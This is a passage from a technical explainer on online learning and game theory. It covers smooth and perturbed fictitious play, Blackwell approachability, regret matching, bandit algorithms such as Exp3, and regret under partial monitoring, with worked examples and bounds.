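Economists arrived at nearly the same rule by modifying fictitious play. Smooth fictitious play chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected payoff against past frequencies plus a small bonus for randomness. The usual bonus is the entropy of the probabilities divided by a number β. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all actions are equally likely. The solution is the logit rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to

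exp(β × the action's average payoff against past frequencies).

Fudenberg and Levine studied this rule in 1995 as cautious fictitious play. The average payoff before round t is U_{t−1}(a)/(t − 1), so the logit rule is exponential weights with η = β/(t − 1). The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) treat the two as in effect the same algorithm. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that computer scientists also call smooth fictitious play "follow the regularized leader".

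A constant β corresponds to a learning rate η that falls like 1/t. This is too fast for full consistency, because the policy never stops randomizing, even when the evidence is overwhelming. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and β is 10, the policy keeps predicting tails in about 12 per cent of rounds, so its average regret settles at about 0.024.

The bound for decreasing learning rates shows that a constant β gives ε-consistency with ε = (ln N)/β, the largest possible entropy bonus per round. For two actions, β = 70 brings ε below 0.01. Fudenberg and Levine proved more generally that smooth fictitious play is ε-consistent for any chosen ε > 0 if β is large enough.

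Full consistency requires β to grow, but not too quickly. Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi asked whether such "vanishingly smooth" fictitious play is consistent. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, proved that it is when β_n, the value after n rounds, grows without bound but never exceeds n^ν for some fixed ν below 1. Their theorem also covers bonuses other than entropy. The bonus must be strongly curved, and its slope must become infinite as any action's probability approaches zero, so every action keeps some chance of being played.

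They also give an example in which the policy fails with β_n = n. The game is matching pennies, the outcomes alternate, and the policy starts with a slight prior belief in tails. The gap between the two frequencies shrinks like 1/n while β grows like n, so the policy never becomes close to indifferent. In the long run it wins about 42 per cent of the odd rounds and 34 per cent of the even ones. A constant action wins 50 per cent, so average regret approaches 0.12. In exponential weights, β_n = n means a constant learning rate of 1, for which the bound on average regret is 1/8, or 0.125, only slightly above the regret in this example.

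For the logit rule with β_t = t^ν, the potential argument bounds average regret by roughly (ln N)/T^ν + 1/(8ν T^{1−ν}). Both terms vanish for every ν between 0 and 1, and ν = 1/2 gives the best rate, corresponding to the usual learning rate proportional to 1/√t. Faure and Benaïm's proof, which approximates the learning process by a continuous-time system, is more general but gives no rates. *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* later obtained explicit rates.

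### Random noise and the perturbed leader

Hannan's own method keeps the best-reply step of fictitious play but randomizes its inputs. In each round, the policy adds random noise to every action's total payoff and plays the action with the highest noisy total. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala revived this approach in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems* and called it "follow the perturbed leader". They explained why it works by counting how often the leader changes, and their argument is easy to restate for payoffs.

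Suppose first that the outcome sequence is fixed before play begins. The expected payoff in each round then depends only on the distribution of that round's noise, so the policy's total expected payoff would be the same if it drew the noise once, at the start, and reused it in every round. With reused noise, the policy is fictitious play with an imaginary round 0 in which each action's payoff was its noise.

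Let the noise for each action be an independent draw from the exponential distribution with mean m. If the noise exceeds some level v, the probability that it also exceeds v + 1 is at least e^{−1/m}, whatever v is. The current leader's noise exceeds the level it needs to beat the other actions. One round can raise that level by at most 1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. So the probability that the leader loses its place in a round is at most 1 − e^{−1/m}, which is less than 1/m, and the expected number of switches over T rounds is at most T/m.

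Fictitious play loses at most one point for each switch, but here the imaginary round also has a cost, because noise can make a poor action look good. The expected value of the largest of N noise terms is at most m(1 + ln N), while the noise of the truly best action averages m. The difference is at most m ln N. Therefore

expected regret ≤ m ln N + T/m.

The best choice is m = √(T / ln N), which gives a bound of 2√(T ln N). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the noise has a mean of about 120, the policy with reused noise switches at most about 83 times on average, and the regret bound is 167 points. The alternating sequence that defeats fictitious play in every round changes the totals by only one point at a time, which is almost never enough to overturn the gap that noise of this size creates between the two actions.

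The distribution of the noise matters when there are many actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that noise drawn uniformly from an interval gives a bound of 2√(TN), which grows with √N instead of √(ln N).

| Policy | Bound on expected regret | N = 2, T = 10,000 | N = 1,000, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, T known | √(T ln N / 2) | 59 | 186 |
| Exponential weights, decreasing η | √(T ln N) | 83 | 263 |
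| Exponential weights, doubling trick | 3.41 √(T ln N / 2) | 201 | 634 |
| Perturbed leader, exponential noise, T known | 2√(T ln N) | 167 | 526 |
| Perturbed leader, uniform noise, T known | 2√(TN) | 283 | 6,325 |

Reusing the noise is safe only when the opponent is oblivious. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restricts its version of the proof in the same way. In matching pennies, an opponent who watches the agent's actions can play against its current choice until it switches. From the timing of the switch, the opponent learns the difference between the two noise terms to within one point and can then predict every action, so the agent wins at most two rounds in the whole game. Drawing fresh noise in every round prevents this. The policy's probabilities then depend only on past outcomes, so the regret bound also holds against reactive opponents, and the martingale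 argument extends it to actual payoffs. With fresh noise, however, the agent may change its action often, even though the expected payoff is the same. Kalai and Vempala recommend reusing the noise when switching is burdensome and the environment is oblivious.

The method is most useful for problems with a huge number of structured actions. Consider a driver who crosses a grid of 20 by 20 city blocks every day, always heading north or east, and afterwards learns the travel time on every street segment. There are about 138 billion routes but only 840 segments. Implemented directly, exponential weights would need a weight for every route, whereas the perturbed leader needs only a noisy total of past travel times for each segment, from which any standard shortest-path algorithm can find the quickest route. Kalai and Vempala prove that this works whenever an action's loss is a sum of such components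 and the agent can efficiently find the best action for known totals. Other researchers had already devised efficient versions of exponential weights for some of these problems, including shortest paths, but each needed its own construction.

Xiao (2015) shows that adding noise and using exponential weights are identical methods for one noise distribution. The noise for each action a is −(1/η) ln E_a, where the E_a are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The action with the highest noisy total is then the one with the smallest E_a exp(−η U(a)), which is an exponential variable with rate exp(η U(a)). The probability that one such variable is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the exponential weights formula.

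For other noise distributions, the probabilities match some form of smooth fictitious play, with a different bonus in place of entropy. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (2025) explains that this is because the probability of playing an action equals the slope of the expected highest noisy total with respect to that action's total. But some bonuses correspond to no noise distribution, according to *Self-Concordant Perturbations for Linear Bandits* (2025). *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends Hannan's idea to noise that adapts during play, in a setting where the agent sees only its own payoffs.

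### Sampling the past

The policies so far need a suitable learning rate or amount of noise. In *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, Zifan Li and Ambuj Tewari study one that needs neither. Before each round, the agent flips a fair coin for every past round and keeps the rounds where the coin lands heads. It then plays a best reply to the outcomes in this sample, breaking ties at random.

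Sampling also adds noise, since each past payoff gets either twice its average weight or none. The noise grows automatically as the history gets longer. Suppose heads and tails have each come up 5,000 times in matching pennies. The difference between their counts in the sample has a standard deviation of 50. The sample is therefore exactly tied less than 1 per cent of the time, so one more outcome can rarely change the agent's choice.

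Li and Tewari turn this observation into a bound for every game. As with Hannan's method, they fix the outcomes and imagine that the agent reuses its coin flips. Regret then depends on how likely the action with the best sampled total is to change in each round. For one action to overtake another, the difference between their sampled totals must already be close to zero. A theorem that Paul Erdős proved in 1945, extending work by Littlewood and Offord, limits the chance of this. If n numbers are each at least 1 in size and receive random plus or minus signs, their sum falls in any given short interval with probability at most a constant divided by √n. So the probability of a change after t rounds is of order 1/√t, and adding these probabilities over T rounds gives a total of order √T.

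The theorem does not directly apply to rounds with very small payoff differences, so Li and Tewari sort the rounds into groups with differences of similar size and treat each group separately. This adds a factor to the bound, but the number of groups grows only like log log T, so the factor grows very slowly. Average regret falls at the rate N²√(log log T / T).

The result establishes consistency, but its explicit bound is of little use for short runs. With two actions, the bound stays above the largest possible regret for about the first 236,000 rounds. It also grows much faster with the number of actions than the bound for exponential weights, and Li and Tewari give a lower bound that suggests the method itself causes part of this growth. The agent must also flip new coins for the whole history in every round. If it reuses old flips, a reactive opponent can make its regret grow in proportion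 to T, as with Hannan's noise.

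## How does Blackwell's approachability theorem prove consistency?

Blackwell's theory of approachability gives a geometric way to prove Hannan consistency without starting from fictitious play. The regret for each action is one coordinate of a vector, and the agent chooses actions to move the average of that vector towards the region where no coordinate is positive. The resulting policy can be stated in one sentence and has no learning rate to set.

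### Steering an average towards a set

In a repeated game with vector payoffs, the agent receives a vector v(a, y) in each round instead of a number. The coordinates might stand for different goods or objectives. A target set C of vectors is approachable if the agent has a policy that makes the distance between the average payoff vector and C tend to zero with probability one, whatever the opponent does.

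Blackwell found a test for this that involves only single rounds. It uses half-spaces, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). In the form that Hart and Mas-Colell give, the theorem has two parts:

- A closed convex set C is approachable if and only if every half-space containing C is approachable.
- A half-space is approachable if and only if the agent has a probability distribution over actions that keeps the expected payoff vector inside it, whatever the outcome.

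The proof constructs the policy. Suppose the average payoff after t rounds, v̄_t, lies outside C, and let c_t be the point of C nearest to it. A boundary through c_t, perpendicular to the line from c_t to v̄_t, separates C from v̄_t. The agent chooses probabilities that keep the next expected payoff on C's side of this boundary. If the average is already in C, the agent can choose any action.

The next payoff may still land far from C, because the half-space is much larger than C. To see why this does little harm, write the new average as

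v̄_{t+1} − c_t = [ t (v̄_t − c_t) + (v_{t+1} − c_t) ] / (t + 1)

and square the length of both sides. The cross term contains the inner product of v̄_t − c_t and v_{t+1} − c_t, and the choice of half-space makes its expected value at most zero. Let d_t be the distance from v̄_t to C. The new distance d_{t+1} cannot exceed the distance from v̄_{t+1} to c_t, so

E[(t + 1)² d_{t+1}²] ≤ E[t² d_t²] + K²,

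where K is the greatest possible distance between a payoff vector and c_t. Adding these inequalities over T rounds gives an expected distance of at most K/√T. The agent can ignore any part of C that no average payoff could reach, so K is at most 2L if no payoff vector is longer than L. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, state the bound in this form, as 2L/√T.

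An equivalent condition is often easier to check. A closed convex set C is approachable if and only if, for every probability distribution over outcomes, the agent has a reply whose expected payoff vector lies in C. The agent may choose this reply knowing the distribution. The minimax theorem, applied to one direction at a time, proves the equivalence. If the second condition fails for some distribution, the opponent can keep the average payoff vector away from C by drawing every outcome from that distribution.

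Blackwell's theorem extends the minimax theorem from scalar payoffs to vector payoffs, but the extension holds for the long-run average, not for a single round.

### Regret as a vector payoff

To apply the theorem, Hart and Mas-Colell give the agent a vector payoff r(a, y) with one coordinate for each action k:

r_k(a, y) = u(k, y) − u(a, y).

Coordinate k of each round's payoff vector is what the agent would have gained in that round by playing k instead of its actual action. The average of coordinate k over T rounds is the average regret for not having always played k, and the largest coordinate of the average vector is the average regret R_T / T. A policy is therefore Hannan-consistent exactly when its average vector approaches the nonpositive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate.

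In matching pennies, the vectors are as follows, with the regret for heads first and the regret for tails second.

| | Outcome heads | Outcome tails |
|---|---|---|
| Announce heads | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Announce tails | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In a single round, no choice of probabilities guarantees that both expected regrets are nonpositive. If the agent announces heads with probability p, the expected regret vector is (1 − p, −p) after heads and (p − 1, p) after tails, and at least one of these has a positive coordinate. But if the agent knew the probability of heads, it could announce the likelier side, and neither expected regret would be positive. The same is true in every game, because no action does better than a best reply against a known distribution. The second condition therefore always holds, so the nonpositive orthant is approachable and a Hannan-consistent policy exists.

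### Regret matching

The half-space condition also identifies a policy. The half-spaces that matter consist of the vectors x with λ_1 x_1 + … + λ_N x_N ≤ 0, where the weights λ are nonnegative and add up to one. Hart and Mas-Colell noticed that the agent can stay inside such a half-space by using the weights themselves as its probabilities. Whatever the outcome y, the weighted sum of expected regrets is then

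(sum over k of λ_k u(k, y)) − (sum over j of λ_j u(j, y)) = 0.

To find the weights, take the point of the orthant nearest to the current regret vector. This point has zeros in place of the vector's positive coordinates, so subtracting it from the vector leaves only the positive regrets. Blackwell's policy therefore plays each action with probability proportional to its positive cumulative regret. If the cumulative regrets of three actions are 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced this rule in a 1998 working paper and called it regret matching.

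To prove its bound, let R_t be the vector of cumulative regrets after t rounds, and let R_t⁺ be R_t with its negative coordinates replaced by zero. Because the probabilities are proportional to R_t⁺, the expected regret vector for the next round is perpendicular to R_t⁺. In the example, suppose the three actions would earn 1, 0 and 1 in the next round. The agent's expected payoff is 3/4, so the expected regrets are 1/4, −3/4 and 1/4. Their inner product with R_t⁺ = (3, 1, 0) is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0.

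Since replacing negative coordinates by zero before adding the new regrets cannot shorten the positive part of the result,

|R_{t+1}⁺|² ≤ |R_t⁺|² + 2 R_t⁺ · r_{t+1} + |r_{t+1}|².

The middle term has expected value zero. The last is at most N, because each of the N coordinates lies between −1 and 1. The expected squared length therefore grows by at most N per round and is at most NT after T rounds. No single regret exceeds the length of the positive part, so

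expected regret ≤ √(NT), and expected average regret ≤ √(N/T).

When no regret is positive, R_t⁺ is zero and the inequality holds for any action. The proof conditions on the whole history before each round, so it covers reactive opponents directly. The lemma from the first section would not apply, because regret matching depends on the agent's own past draws.

Vianney Perchet shows in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* that the probability of average regret ever exceeding a given margin in later rounds falls exponentially with the number of rounds already played, which implies convergence with probability one. With two actions, the probability that average regret reaches 0.1 at any time after round 100,000 is at most about 0.12 per cent.

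### What the rule gains and loses

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for regret matching is about 141 points, compared with 59 for exponential weights with the best learning rate. Part of the gap comes from a loose step in the proof. The regret for the action just played is always zero, so N − 1 can replace N, which lowers the bound to 100. With 1,000 actions, the bound is about 3,160 points for regret matching and 186 for exponential weights.

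Perchet attributes the difference to what each policy controls. Regret matching limits the length of the whole regret vector, and its rate is optimal for that purpose. But Hannan consistency depends only on the largest regret. If a thousand actions each have a regret of 10 points, the vector is about 316 points long, while the largest regret is only 10. Exponential weights limits a smooth approximation to the largest regret, so extra actions worsen its rate much less.

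Regret matching needs no tuning. The agent does not have to know the number of rounds. It does not have to know the scale of the payoffs either, since multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the probabilities of its actions unchanged. Hart and Mas-Colell add that the payoff function may change from round to round, provided the agent learns afterwards which one applied.

The alternating sequence that defeats fictitious play in every round causes this policy little regret. The regrets for heads and tails always stay within one point of each other, so once both are large, the policy announces each side about half the time. Its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is roughly 60 points, compared with 5,000 for fictitious play.

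But regret matching can't exploit the alternation either. When some actions have positive regret, it plays only those, and playing an action leaves that action's regret unchanged. If the agent also chooses an action with zero regret whenever none is positive, its largest regret never falls below zero. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this for every policy that avoids actions with negative regret, generalizing the result of Monderer, Samet and Sela for fictitious play. Such a policy never does better than the best constant action in hindsight, even when the pattern is obvious.

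Blackwell's original reduction used a different vector, containing the agent's payoff and an indicator of which outcome occurred. Its average consists of the average payoff z and the empirical distribution f of outcomes. The target is the set of pairs with z ≥ V(f), where V is the best-reply payoff from the definition of the benchmark. This set is convex because V is a maximum of linear functions, and for any known distribution of outcomes, a best reply reaches it. According to Perchet, this version bounds average regret by a multiple of √(M/T), where M is the number of outcomes, so it can be the better choice when there are far more actions than outcomes.

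### A general class of consistent policies

Blackwell's agent steers straight towards the nearest point of the target. Hart and Mas-Colell worked out which other directions are good enough. For policies that depend only on the current vector of average regrets, they prove that two conditions guarantee Hannan consistency in every finite game:

- The probabilities are proportional to the gradient of a continuously differentiable function of the regret vector, called the potential.
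- Whenever some regret is positive, the average of the regrets, weighted by the probabilities, is positive.

The second condition means that the agent's mixture of actions would have earned more against the past frequencies of outcomes than the agent actually earned, though the mixture need not be a best reply to those frequencies. An agent that always repeats a bad action violates this condition.

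One family of potentials gives each action a probability proportional to a fixed power of its positive regret. A power of 1 gives regret matching. The policy approaches fictitious play as the power grows, and approaches an even choice among actions with positive regret as the power falls to zero.

| Policy | Probabilities for regrets 3, 1 and −2 | Hannan-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every positive regret | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | no |
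| Regret matching (power 1) | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | yes |
| Power 2 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | yes |
| Power 4 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | yes |
| Fictitious play | 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Exponential weights, fixed η = 0.5 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | only ε-consistent |

Both extremes of the family fail because their probabilities jump: those of fictitious play when the leading action changes, and those of the equal-chance policy when a regret changes sign. In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit the equal-chance policy by showing heads when only the regret for tails is positive, and tails otherwise. If the agent starts by wrongly announcing heads, its average regret settles near 1/3.

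The directions must come from a potential as well as being continuous. Hart and Mas-Colell show this with a game whose target is a single point and an agent that always steers at a fixed angle to the direct line to it. Each step satisfies the half-space condition, but the opponent can keep the average spiralling around the target without approaching it.

Smooth fictitious play fits into the theory slightly differently. Like fictitious play, it depends only on how well each action would have done against past frequencies, not on what the agent actually earned. Adding the same amount to every regret therefore leaves its choice unchanged. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for the nonpositive orthant, only the largest regret can serve as a potential with this property. Its gradient jumps at ties, and the resulting policy is fictitious play. So no policy in their class can approach the orthant exactly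 without using realized payoffs.

Smooth fictitious play avoids the jump by approaching a slightly larger set with a rounded corner. With the entropy bonus, this set consists of the vectors x of average regrets for which

(1/β) ln( exp(βx_1) + … + exp(βx_N) ) ≤ (ln N)/β.

The left-hand side is at least as large as every coordinate, so every average regret in the set is at most (ln N)/β, the ε found earlier for a constant β. This limit does not apply to policies with a growing β, because they also depend on the round number and so are outside the class.

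### Regret, calibration and approachability from one another

Perchet also shows that a method for achieving approachability, regret minimization or calibration can be used to construct methods for the other two, although some of these constructions require a stronger form of regret than external regret.

A forecaster can become calibrated by using a policy with no internal regret, which leaves no gain from replacing every use of one action by another. Suppose the forecaster chooses the chance of rain from a fixed list and incurs the squared error as a loss. If it rains on half the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, the average loss on those days is 0.29, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have reduced it to 0.25. In general, replacing a forecast with one closer to the observed frequency lowers the loss, so a forecaster with no internal regret becomes calibrated, up to the spacing of the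 list. The approachability theorem supplies a policy with no internal regret if the regret vector has a coordinate for each pair of actions.

An agent can achieve low regret by making calibrated forecasts of the outcome probabilities and playing a best reply to each forecast. Calibration means that, over all the rounds with a given forecast, each outcome occurs about as often as forecast. The agent's action is therefore nearly the best constant action for those rounds, so no constant action can do much better over the whole game.

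**Approachability from calibration.** The agent again forecasts outcomes, but it answers each forecast with a reply that puts the expected payoff vector in C. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the average payoff over the rounds with a given forecast lies close to C. The overall average is a weighted average of these, and since C is convex, it is also close to C.

Jacob Abernethy, Peter Bartlett and Elad Hazan showed in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) that a regret-minimizing algorithm can be used to achieve approachability. The argument is simplest when the target is the origin. The distance from the average payoff v̄ to the origin is the largest value of θ · v̄ over all vectors θ of length at most one. In each round, let a regret-minimizing algorithm choose a direction θ_t, with θ_t · v_t as its payoff. The agent then plays an action for which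 this payoff has an expected value of at most zero, which the half-space condition makes possible. The best fixed direction in hindsight would have had an average payoff equal to the distance, while the algorithm's expected average payoff is at most zero. The expected distance is therefore at most the algorithm's expected average regret, which tends to zero.

In this auxiliary problem, Blackwell's policy always picks the direction with the best payoff so far, just as fictitious play does with actions. That rule can fail against an unrestricted opponent, but it works here because the agent chooses actions that keep the chosen direction's expected payoff from being positive.

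Calibration also follows directly from approachability. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) credits this reduction to Foster in 1999 and to Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000, and notes that the reduction gives a 1/√T rate for calibration to within a fixed margin.

Because of these equivalences, each problem can be solved with tools from the others, but the conversion may be inefficient or slow. Lee and colleagues note that Perchet's conversions between approachability and calibration can be inefficient. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, examine when the conversion to regret preserves the best possible rate as well as convergence. They find a tight conversion for every approachability problem, but only to a more general form of regret.

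Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan used their conversion to obtain the first efficient calibration algorithm. For yes-or-no events, it finds each forecast by binary search, so the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Lee and colleagues recently added a fourth problem to the group, gradient equilibrium, which requires the average gradient of the losses at the agent's decisions to tend to zero. Gradient descent with a constant step size achieves this in suitable problems, and their conversion turns it into a regret-minimizing algorithm that needs neither a tuned step size nor the number of rounds.

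## What if the policy sees only its own payoff, or less?

The policies described so far use the payoffs that every action would have earned in each round. But often the agent learns only what its own action earned. For example, a sender who routes data packets through a network learns the delay only on the chosen route. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines sees only the payout of the one just played.

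*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the game-theoretic version of this problem to Alfredo Baños. In 1968 Baños studied an agent who knows its own actions but not the game, and who sees only its own payoffs. He proved that such an agent can average at least the minmax value in the long run, with probability one. His strategies keep the same probabilities within each block of rounds, and use longer blocks over time. Nimrod Megiddo reached the same value in *On repeated games with incomplete information played by non-Bayesian players* (1980). Hannan consistency requires more than the minmax value, but it is also achievable with bandit feedback.

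### Estimating payoffs the agent did not see

The agent can estimate the missing payoffs because it knows the probabilities with which it chose. After round t, it sets

û_t(a) = u(a, y_t) / p_t(a) if a is the action it took, and û_t(a) = 0 for every other action.

This is importance weighting. The agent observes action a only with probability p_t(a), so dividing by that probability makes up for the rounds in which it sees nothing. Given the history and the outcome, the expected value of the estimate is

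p_t(a) × u(a, y_t)/p_t(a) + (1 − p_t(a)) × 0 = u(a, y_t),

so the estimate is unbiased for every action with a positive probability. The calculation relies on the timing assumption from earlier, that the outcome does not depend on the current random draw.

A single estimate can be far from the action's true payoff. If an action has probability 0.1 and would earn 0.6, its estimate is 6 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest.

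In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applied exponential weights to these estimates and called the policy Exp3. They also made the agent choose uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, since an action with poor early results might otherwise never be tried again. Gilles Stoltz later noticed that the agent does not need these extra trials if it estimates losses instead of payoffs. An action that the agent does not play in a round then has an estimated loss of 0, which makes it more attractive.

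The regret bound for the loss version follows the earlier proof for exponential weights. Let ℓ_t(a) = 1 − u(a, y_t) be the loss of action a, and ℓ̂_t(a) its importance-weighted estimate. Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, because the estimates can be much larger than 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 instead, which holds for all x ≥ 0. For any constant action k, comparing the two estimates of the total weight then gives

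sum of ℓ_t(a_t) − sum of ℓ̂_t(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) × sum of ℓ_t(a_t)²/p_t(a_t),

where each sum runs over all T rounds. Now take expected values. The estimated losses of k become its true losses. In the last sum, action a appears with probability p_t(a) and contributes at most 1/p_t(a), so its expected contribution is at most 1, however rarely the agent plays it. The N actions together contribute at most N per round. Therefore

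expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηNT/2,

and the best learning rate, η = √(2 ln N / (NT)), gives

expected regret ≤ √(2NT ln N).

With full information the bound was √(T ln N / 2), which is smaller by a factor of 2√N. The factor of 2 comes from the cruder inequality. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the remaining √N to seeing one payoff per round instead of all N.

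| Number of actions | Bound over 10,000 rounds, full information | Bound over 10,000 rounds, bandit feedback | Rounds until the bound is 0.01 per round, full information | Rounds until the bound is 0.01 per round, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 167 | 3,466 | 27,726 |
| 10 | 107 | 679 | 11,513 | 460,517 |
| 1,000 | 186 | none below 10,000 | 34,539 | 138 million |

The loss of information is a modest handicap when the agent has two actions, but with a thousand actions the agent needs 4,000 times as many rounds as it would with full information to get the same guarantee.

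No policy can avoid most of this regret. Suppose there are ten actions and 10,000 rounds. Nine actions pay 1 with probability 0.5, and one pays 1 with probability 0.532. Some action gets at most 1,000 trials, which is too few to detect an advantage this small reliably. If that action is the good one, the agent loses about 0.032 in most rounds, or roughly 300 points in total. In general, the largest advantage that can go undetected is about √(N/T), so the regret is of order √(NT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound of √(NT)/20. They also report that Jean-Yves Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm from the upper bound in 2009, so √(NT) is the exact rate of growth.

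### From expected regret to Hannan consistency

The bound for Exp3 does not by itself prove Hannan consistency, because it limits only the expected loss relative to each constant action separately. That is enough if the environment is oblivious and one cares only about averages. Against a reactive opponent, however, outcomes depend on the agent's random choices, and so does which action is best in hindsight. As with regret matching, the lemma that extends proofs to reactive opponents doesn't apply. The estimates are also very noisy, since the estimate for an action with probability p has variance of order 1/p, and nothing in Exp3 stops p from becoming tiny.

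Auer and colleagues solved both problems with a variant called Exp3.P. In the form that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, the agent adds a bonus of β/p_t(a) to the estimated payoff of every action in every round, whether or not it played that action. The bonus is largest for the actions it plays least, whose estimates are the least reliable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true total payoff of an action then exceeds its estimated total by at most ln(1/δ)/β. The agent is therefore unlikely to underrate the best action by much. With some uniform exploration and suitable parameters, actual regret is at most

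5.15 √(NT ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two actions and δ at one per cent, this comes to about 0.17 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.017 after a million. *Explore no more* (2015) obtains guarantees of the same kind without uniform exploration, by using loss estimates that are deliberately a little too low.

Auer and colleagues then use the doubling trick to handle an unknown T and prove that the resulting policy is Hannan-consistent. The agent needs to know only its own list of actions and the range of its payoffs, not the payoff function, the number of other players or what they chose.

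Many popular bandit policies lack this property. The best known, UCB (upper confidence bound), plays the action with the highest plausible average payoff given the results so far. When payoffs are independent draws from fixed distributions, its regret grows only like ln T. This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(NT), because the logarithmic rate holds for fixed distributions as T grows, whereas the lower bound applies to the hardest distributions for each T. But UCB is deterministic, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that its regret grows in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences. In 2012 Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins devised a policy that comes within logarithmic factors of both guarantees, so an agent need not decide in advance which kind of environment it faces.

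Some problems lie between bandit feedback and full information. For example, the agent may be allowed to see all N payoffs, but only in m of the T rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the smallest achievable regret is then of order T√(ln N / m), and that the agent can come close to it by tossing a biased coin to decide when to look. The average regret per round is therefore of order √(ln N / m), which does not depend on T when m is fixed.

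### When the agent sees only a signal

In partial monitoring, the agent may not see even its own payoff. It receives a signal that depends on its action and the outcome, and it knows in advance how these two determine the signal and the payoff. An online shop that sets a price, for example, learns whether the customer bought the item, but not how much the customer would have paid.

Hannan consistency is impossible when the signals are poor enough. The simplest case is matching pennies with no signal, which Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, calls "matching pennies in the dark". The agent behaves the same way whether the outcome is always heads or always tails. If it announces heads in a share q of the rounds, its average regret is 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

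Informative signals can also leave out what matters. The following game adapts an example from *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, by Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz. After each round, the agent sees a green or red light, whatever action it took.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the risky action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of the safe action | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
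| Chance of a green light | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Suppose the light is green in 80 per cent of rounds. This could happen because outcome 2 occurs every time, in which case the safe action is best, or because outcomes 1 and 3 occur at random in 80 and 20 per cent of rounds, in which case the risky action averages 0.8. The lights follow the same distribution in both cases, so the agent plays the risky action in the same share r of rounds. Its expected average regret is r/2 in the first case and 0.3(1 − r) in the second. The larger of these is smallest at r = 0.375, where both are about 0.19, so no Hannan-consistent policy exists.

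### Rustichini's benchmark

Aldo Rustichini proposed a fairer standard in *Minimizing Regret*, published in 1999. It credits the agent only with what the signals could have told it. Let f_T be the empirical distribution of outcomes, as before. Call a distribution q compatible with f_T if, for every action, q would produce the same distribution of signals as f_T. The benchmark is

max over p of [ min over all q compatible with f_T of u(p, q) ],

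where p is a probability distribution over actions and u(p, q) is its expected payoff against q. It is the best average payoff that the agent could guarantee if it knew the long-run frequencies of the signals, but nothing else about the outcomes.

In the game with the lights, if the light is green in 80 per cent of rounds, the benchmark is 1/2, which the safe action guarantees. If the light is green in 95 per cent of rounds, every compatible distribution puts at least 75 per cent on outcome 1, so the benchmark rises to 0.75. In matching pennies in the dark, the benchmark is 1/2, and the agent reaches it by tossing a fair coin. When the signals reveal every outcome, the only distribution compatible with f_T is f_T itself, and the benchmark is the usual V(f_T).

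A policy can't guarantee more than this benchmark, because even an agent that knew the signal frequencies from the start could be facing the worst distribution compatible with them. Rustichini proved that in every finite game, some policy does guarantee the benchmark in the long run, meaning that with probability one, the upper limit of its average shortfall is at most zero. But his proof used abstract results on approachability and did not supply a usable algorithm.

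Lugosi and colleagues gave the first explicit and efficient policies. These treat the guaranteed payoff (the minimum in the formula) as a function of the agent's probabilities, and use its slope to decide which actions to favour. The rates at which average regret vanishes depend on the type of signal:

| Signal depends on | Signal is deterministic | Signal is random |
|---|---|---|
| the outcome only | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/4) √(ln T) |
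| the outcome and the action | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/5) √(ln T) |

The rates for deterministic signals are the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. For the version of the problem that Lattimore studies, a method that Joon Kwon and Vianney Perchet published in 2017 achieves a rate of T^(−1/3) in general, and for some games no method can achieve a faster rate.

### Four classes of games

Many games with partial monitoring still allow Hannan consistency in the original sense. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, in *Regret minimization under partial monitoring* (2006), showed that average regret in such games can always vanish at the rate T^(−1/3), and that no policy can improve on this rate in all of them. Total regret then grows like T^(2/3), but in some games it grows only like √T, and they asked which games these are.

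Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the answer for all finite games. One of their examples is a simple spam filter. If the filter classifies a message, it never finds out whether it was right. It can also answer "don't know", at a cost c between 0 and 1, and then learns what the message was. In terms of payoffs, the game is:

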